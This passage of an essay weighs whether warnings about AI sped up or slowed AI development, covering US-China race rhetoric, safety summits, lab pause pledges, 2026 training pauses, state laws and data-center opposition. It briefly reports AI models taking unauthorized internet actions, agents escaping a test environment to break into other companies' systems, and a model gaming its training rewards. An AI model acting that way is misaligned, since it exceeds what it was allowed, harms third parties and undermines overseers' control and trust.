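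### When danger became a reason to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published his essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that a lead of only months could then be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to build about a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity to beat China.

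Aschenbrenner gave the danger of superintelligence as one reason to hurry. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up some of it to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. In his plan, once American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on who could build superintelligence.

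This argument has some merit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model too, a leader with a bigger lead takes fewer risks. But a rival that sees the lead growing may also hurry, and Rendall and colleagues doubt several of the argument's other steps. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead. Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in an administration that wants "global AI dominance". An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

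Many people read the essay, but Transformer does not connect it to any official decision. Its clearest practical result was the hedge fund Aschenbrenner started soon afterwards, which had grown to over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Some money did therefore follow a warning about AI, but the fund is well under 1% of what the four hyperscalers spent in 2025. Buying shares in an existing company also does not necessarily help it build anything.

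In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while keeping the best chips from its rivals. He called this an entente strategy and credited it to a draft from RAND, a policy research organization. Authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share AI's economic benefits or face a much stronger military alliance. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies had won and kept their advantage.

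Amodei had signed the extinction statement the year before, so he is a good example of someone who both warned about AI and called for one side to win. It is harder to show that his essay changed policy, because the chip controls were already two years old and he was mostly defending them.

The next administration did not follow Amodei's advice on chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. American companies were already scaling up quickly, which was Amodei's other recommendation.

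In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Of the three proposals, only this one came from an official body. *The Manhattan Trap*, written the following month, argued that such a race would defeat its own purpose.

The commission's job is to study rivalry with China, so it would not have needed an extinction warning to recommend more rivalry. The administration's 2025 AI plan also took a different approach and sought to make building easier for private companies.

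### The Biden officials

The best evidence that warnings influenced people in power comes from the Biden White House. According to Transformer, key officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, and three ideas spread through Washington's policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom had discussed fast takeoffs and decisive advantages at length in *Superintelligence*, so some of the officials' vocabulary came from the literature on AI's dangers.

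Open Philanthropy, which was worried about global catastrophes, funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation under a new name, so the publication had no obvious reason to portray the foundation as helping to start a race.

By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios in his last days in office that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and which country prevailed.

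We can't easily tell how much the warnings pushed governments to compete, because officials had other reasons to do so. They could try ChatGPT themselves, and they had been worried about China since 2017. The warnings probably made the contest seem more important by suggesting that the winner's lead would be permanent. The Biden administration also issued a directive on AI oversight, so the warnings had not made its officials indifferent to danger.

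### Trump's return

Trump revoked that directive on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason nearly as well as the best American ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. R1 can hardly have prompted a decision made on the day it appeared, but it gave the administration a good argument for keeping to it. This was another demonstration effect, a reaction to what a Chinese company had built.

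The next day Trump presented Stargate, the data center project of OpenAI and its partners, at the White House. Its backers promised American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of jobs. They described AGI as a benefit to humanity, not a threat. That week Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

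In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The dangers he mentioned were those of authoritarian governments using AI for espionage, propaganda and war. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

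The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan called for fewer rules, faster approval of data centers, and more AI in government, especially the military. It discouraged states from writing their own rules. It also contained some measures against particular risks, such as biological weapons, but they were not its main justification.

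Several of Trump's officials did not think AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said winning meant having the world run on American technology, so selling chips abroad counted as progress.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that warnings drove policy in 2025. An official convinced that the first AGI would give its owner lasting control of the world would not sell advanced chips to the main rival. The people pushing hardest for speed cited growth, jobs and China, and treated talk of extinction as an obstacle.

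Trump hardly needed Biden's officials to give him the idea of competing in AI, since he had signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019, during his first term. His officials may still have inherited a race that Biden's officials had taken more seriously because of the warnings. The phrase "race with China" survived the change of government, while the fear of AGI largely did not.

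### The warnings of September 2026

Amodei tested this question on 12 September 2026, when he wrote that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He argued that companies should stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and that democratic governments should negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China. This was very different from the coalition he had proposed in 2024. Altman and Hassabis backed him, and Musk and Nadella indicated that they agreed, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

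Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted it to stay ahead. He called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. Sacks, who had left his post, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He said companies frightened by their own models were free to slow down without anyone's permission.

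Trump's answer treats AI as powerful but not dangerous, which is the combination of beliefs most likely to make a warning backfire. But he had held that position since at least the start of his second term, so it cannot have come from Amodei's essay. Garekar observes that Trump spoke louder as the idea of a slowdown spread. The warning may have made him repeat the race narrative more often, without any clear change in what his government did.

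The Trump administration opposed slowing AI down in general, but it was willing to stop a particular product abruptly when the danger seemed specific and close. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It had to use export control law because the country had no AI safety law. The same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit their new models for government review.

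### Was China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, returned to the subject in 2025 in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He concluded that the story of a race between China and the United States to reach superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

A good deal of evidence in China's own policy suggests that the government is not making a serious effort to build AGI. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. Transformer adds that the government has not concentrated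 the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

Chinese spending also didn't look like a race to AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its initial public offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some of China's most respected scientists doubt that larger language models are the way to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believes that true AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

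But the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and companies can race without instructions from the state. American chip restrictions may also explain part of the gap in spending, and a modest public plan doesn't prove that a secretive government has modest aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the idea that Beijing was already in an all-out contest for superintelligence than against the broader claim that Chinese and American companies compete.

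The sources that support him are also less independent than they look. He co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both that research and his 2025 paper. They do add that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it believes it is in a race either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls.

The idea of a national AI race may have been largely American, but the people who promoted it disagreed about the dangers of AI. Some, such as Altman and Amodei, had warned about AI for years. Others, including Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dismissed those warnings and cited China as a reason to do so. Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China winning "global dominance".

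### A way to avoid rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, offers another explanation. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they think speed will make them more secure. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules did.

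He thinks all three assumptions are wrong. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead would not last. Good rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law will require. In his view, the idea survives because companies want less oversight and politicians like simple stories.

OpenAI's advice to the government on the Action Plan fits this account. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to keep the country from losing to China. The ban did not become law.

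Such lobbying may itself have been partly a response to warnings. Fear of AI led people to propose rules, and the proposals gave companies a reason to spread the race narrative. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funded a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI.

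This is probably the most convincing way that warnings strengthened the national race, because it could work even if no official believed them. But its effect is easy to overstate. Companies would have fought other rules too, and Zuckerberg was already using the argument in 2018 about facial recognition and privacy. If Abiri is right that sensible rules do not slow companies much, then defeating them cannot have sped up AI much either, though his article also implies that the race narrative is more dangerous than its supporters admit.

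### How Beijing read the warnings

Chinese commentators seem to have treated American warnings largely as strategy. In September 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that experts thought both sides of the American argument over slowing AI wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Two months earlier, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators were saying Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing.

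State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe, but this suspicion is reasonable. Amodei had called for democracies to outpace authoritarian countries and keep chips from them, and two years later he asked everyone to slow down. A Chinese reader could easily suspect that the call to slow down was meant to advance his earlier goal.

American talk of winning also made it harder for Chinese people who were worried about AI to argue for guardrails. Transformer reported that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one Chinese participant complained that this had become very difficult because the Action Plan opened by saying the United States was in a race for global dominance. The complaint fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument well, but it is one person's remark, and it was about the race narrative, not the extinction warnings.

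Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* When they met in Washington in September, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that the first session had just taken place, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

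At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. Those calls may have helped, but the plan for talks was already months old.

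On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke in the same address about reconciling competition with responsibility. Earlier that year he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By the end of 2026, at least one senior official was citing AI's dangers as a reason to work with China while still intending to beat it.

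In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues used the extinction statement to argue against racing. They warned that the United States might lose a race with China, that the race might cause a war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build. They thought China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but that American talk could provoke it to start.

They accept that a treaty limiting AI would be hard to verify and might fail as better algorithms let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for research on making AI safe, which either country could do alone and then share, since neither gains if the other loses control of its systems. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

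## What did the warnings slow down?

Warnings about AI may have both sped up and slowed down its development. They had a perverse effect, in Hirschman's sense, only if they sped it up more than they slowed it down. Since 2023 they have contributed to summits, company promises and new laws. The results have mostly been documents, which slow development only if they delay a training run or a release.

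### Bletchley and the safety institutes

In June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test such models. ChatGPT had already brought AI to ministers' attention, but that spring's warnings were probably a big part of why the summit was about safety.

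At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley, calls "if-then commitments" a key part of these frameworks. Under such a commitment, if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

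The institutes cannot block a release, and they test models only when companies volunteer them. No lab is publicly known to have held back a model because an institute objected. Both governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The closest case came in August 2026, when Britain's institute, AISI, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this incident and three that the company found itself, then lists the work it paused afterwards. An institute that grew out of the warnings played some part in a real delay, though its own test also gave the model internet access.

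### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into safety levels and set safeguards for each. Anthropic said it would stop training larger models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", in the wording that *Silent Revision* (2026) preserves.

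The company dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, including software that blocks help with biological weapons. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. It did not name any training run that the pledge had stopped.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. The US government had also shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, the policy would eventually have required some safeguards that no single company could probably provide alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies.

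Competition also mattered. An executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is the two-lab game with a fast rival, in which the slow lab would do better by speeding up.

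In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. But the old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, as an Anthropic employee pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Labs did pause some training that summer, about five months after Anthropic gave up its pledge. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for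 two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

A second slowdown had a different cause. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls.

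Neither slowdown lasted long. OpenAI had also held back its largest planned training run, but restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but Astra was public by 9 September. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then training a much more powerful model, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

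Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks too, and some were still off at the end of August. It had already accepted some delays earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

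It is harder to say how much of this was due to the warnings. Nolan attributes the summer's pauses partly to concern among the labs' own staff, but the companies cite the incidents and their test results. A company whose software has just broken into another company would probably stop to fix it even if nobody had warned about extinction, so the warnings of 2023 aren't needed to explain the two-week pause.

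The Astra slowdown is more clearly connected to the warnings. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. If Anthropic is right that its own policy encouraged OpenAI to write the framework, a promise made in the year of the warnings helped to delay a model nearly three years later. But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI might well have tightened security around such a capable hacking model anyway.

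### What the laws require

The safety tests in California's SB 1047 could have delayed a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Qi notes that its replacement, SB 53, requires only disclosure, not tests of a model's quality. Companies must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds yearly independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

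The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations must test those models against attempted misuse and report serious incidents. But the European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

There is no public sign that any of these laws has delayed a frontier lab's training run or release. The laws may still make voluntary promises harder to break. California can fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework, so by August 2026 OpenAI had a legal reason to slow down work on Astra as well as its voluntary promise. The law may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI did not mention it when explaining the decision.

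A stricter law might not work as intended. Qi considers a rule that makes companies wait a fixed period between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and argues that they would declare it finished sooner. With the numbers used earlier for his model, a three-month wait would leave the first release at just under nine months but cut its quality from 51% of the maximum to about 37%.

This result looks doubtful. If both companies have to wait three months, the delay reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so neither company has a new reason to hurry. By Qi's own profit formula, they should finish when they would have without the delay and release three months later. His case for a minimum standard is stronger, because a company can't meet one by submitting unfinished work.

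### The July letter

In July 2026 employees of rival labs signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 names, which grew to more than 1,300 by September. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

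They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. This was a smaller request than the pause letter's, but many of the people making it built the models. Anthropic declined to sign the pause letter in 2023. By 2026 it wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way of slowing down together as soon as possible, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the new statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

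John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. This could matter a lot in the two-lab game, where each lab copies the speed it expects from the other. A public statement by scientists at both labs makes each a little more confident that the other would slow down too. But the labs would still need a way to check, which is why the signers asked for tools to do so.

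### Washington after Coxon's resignation

Politicians responded quickly to Coxon's resignation in September. Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. He proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, Axios reported. In Britain, a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development, and a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

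Pressure from politicians may have been part of the reason Amodei and the other lab heads endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

The most concrete promise was to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch a company's safety practices. Anthropic made this promise and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues object in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that independent evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything.

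On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

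In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favoring safety did well, the industry's groups did badly, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress doesn't take over until January 2027, and Trump could still veto what it passes. By early December 2026, neither the election nor the proposed bans had stopped a training run.

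### Who is stopping the data centers?

Local opposition to data centers may have held back more spending than the promises and laws combined. In the first quarter of 2026, it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count that Lichtenberg cites. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

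In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area, a larger share than oppose a nuclear plant. People can hold these views without having any opinion about superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to credit this opposition to warnings about extinction.

The timing also suggests that the warnings did not start the backlash against data centers. Polls found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, months before the July letter and Coxon's post. Lichtenberg suggests that the backlash helped Coxon's warning spread, because many people already distrusted the industry. Some opponents of data centers surely fear AI itself, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many.

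The $130 billion also overstates what AI companies lost. A delayed project may go ahead later, and a company can often build a blocked one elsewhere. The projects would have taken years to complete, so the figure can't be compared directly with one year's capital spending.

### Converting dollars into months

To compare a pause of some weeks with a change in spending, we can convert both into time. Suppose spending doubles every *T* months, and something raises it permanently by *x* percent. Spending then reaches any given level earlier than it would have, by

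*T* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *x*/100) months

In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest hyperscalers spent 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate spending doubles every 13.6 months, which gives these conversions:

| Lasting change in spending | Effect on its timing |
|---|---|
| Up 2.4% | 2 weeks earlier |
| Up 10% | 1.9 months earlier |
| Up 84% | 12 months earlier |
| Down 10% | 2.1 months later |

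Suppose the warnings persuaded companies to spend 10% more on AI than they otherwise would have. In 2026, that would account for about $66 billion of the four companies' planned capital spending, and it would have brought the spending forward by 1.9 months. To bring it forward by a whole year, the warnings would have to account for nearly half of the total.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. To illustrate the slowdown, suppose it covered half of a lab's work. The lab would then need 10% more computing to do the same amount, which would set it back by 1.9 months. That would exactly cancel the speedup in the first illustration, but only if every leading lab did the same, since a lab that did this alone would mostly fall behind the others.

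Applied to the data centers, the same formula would give a delay of almost four months if the whole $130 billion had dropped out of the four companies' spending for 2026 and they had never made it up. If the warnings accounted for a tenth of that, their share would be about 11 days.

These figures are months of spending, and AI progress may shift by less. Extra money can raise the price of chips instead of buying more of them. If 10% more spending bought only 5% more chips, the gain would be about one month. Many chips go to serving customers, and researchers need good ideas and time to run experiments as well as computing power. Spending cuts may likewise slow progress by less, because a lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

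### Is early speed worth later restraint?

A defender of the warnings could accept that they sped AI up in its early years and still think they were worth it, because time matters more as AI becomes more dangerous. On this view, a month's delay while AI is starting to design its own successors might allow researchers to find a fatal flaw, whereas a month's delay in 2016 would have achieved little because nobody knew what the dangerous systems would look like. Amodei similarly argues that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make it much safer.

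Suppose the warnings brought AI forward by six months but might later make possible a twelve-month slowdown, and each month gained later is worth three lost early. The trade is then worthwhile if the chance of the slowdown is more than one in six, because 6/(12 × 3) = 1/6. These numbers are invented, but in any such estimate the result depends heavily on how likely the slowdown is.

Some evidence suggests that the early warnings helped make it possible. OpenAI had a framework ready when Astra reached a dangerous level, and senior people who had heard the arguments for years signed the July letter. Lichtenberg describes how ideas that once sounded extreme can become politically acceptable after people repeat them for long enough.

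But Lichtenberg also gives reasons to doubt that repeated warnings explain the reach of Coxon's post. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's drew only about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's drew more than 100 million seven months after Sharma's. Anger about data centers grew a great deal between Sharma's post and Coxon's, and chance often decides which posts spread. If these explain most of Coxon's reach, the earlier warnings deserve less credit for the political response.

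The more serious objection is that the restraint has not yet bound any company. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it, and OpenAI resumed its largest run within weeks. The early acceleration may also have made later restraint more expensive. Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Many of these agreements run for years, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

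They are more hopeful about small beginnings. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees in sport and the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices move too fast. Almost all of them started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. If AI safeguards follow that pattern, a voluntary framework or an evaluator with a badge could grow into something stronger. But they chose only safeguards that had survived, so their sample doesn't show how many similar beginnings failed.
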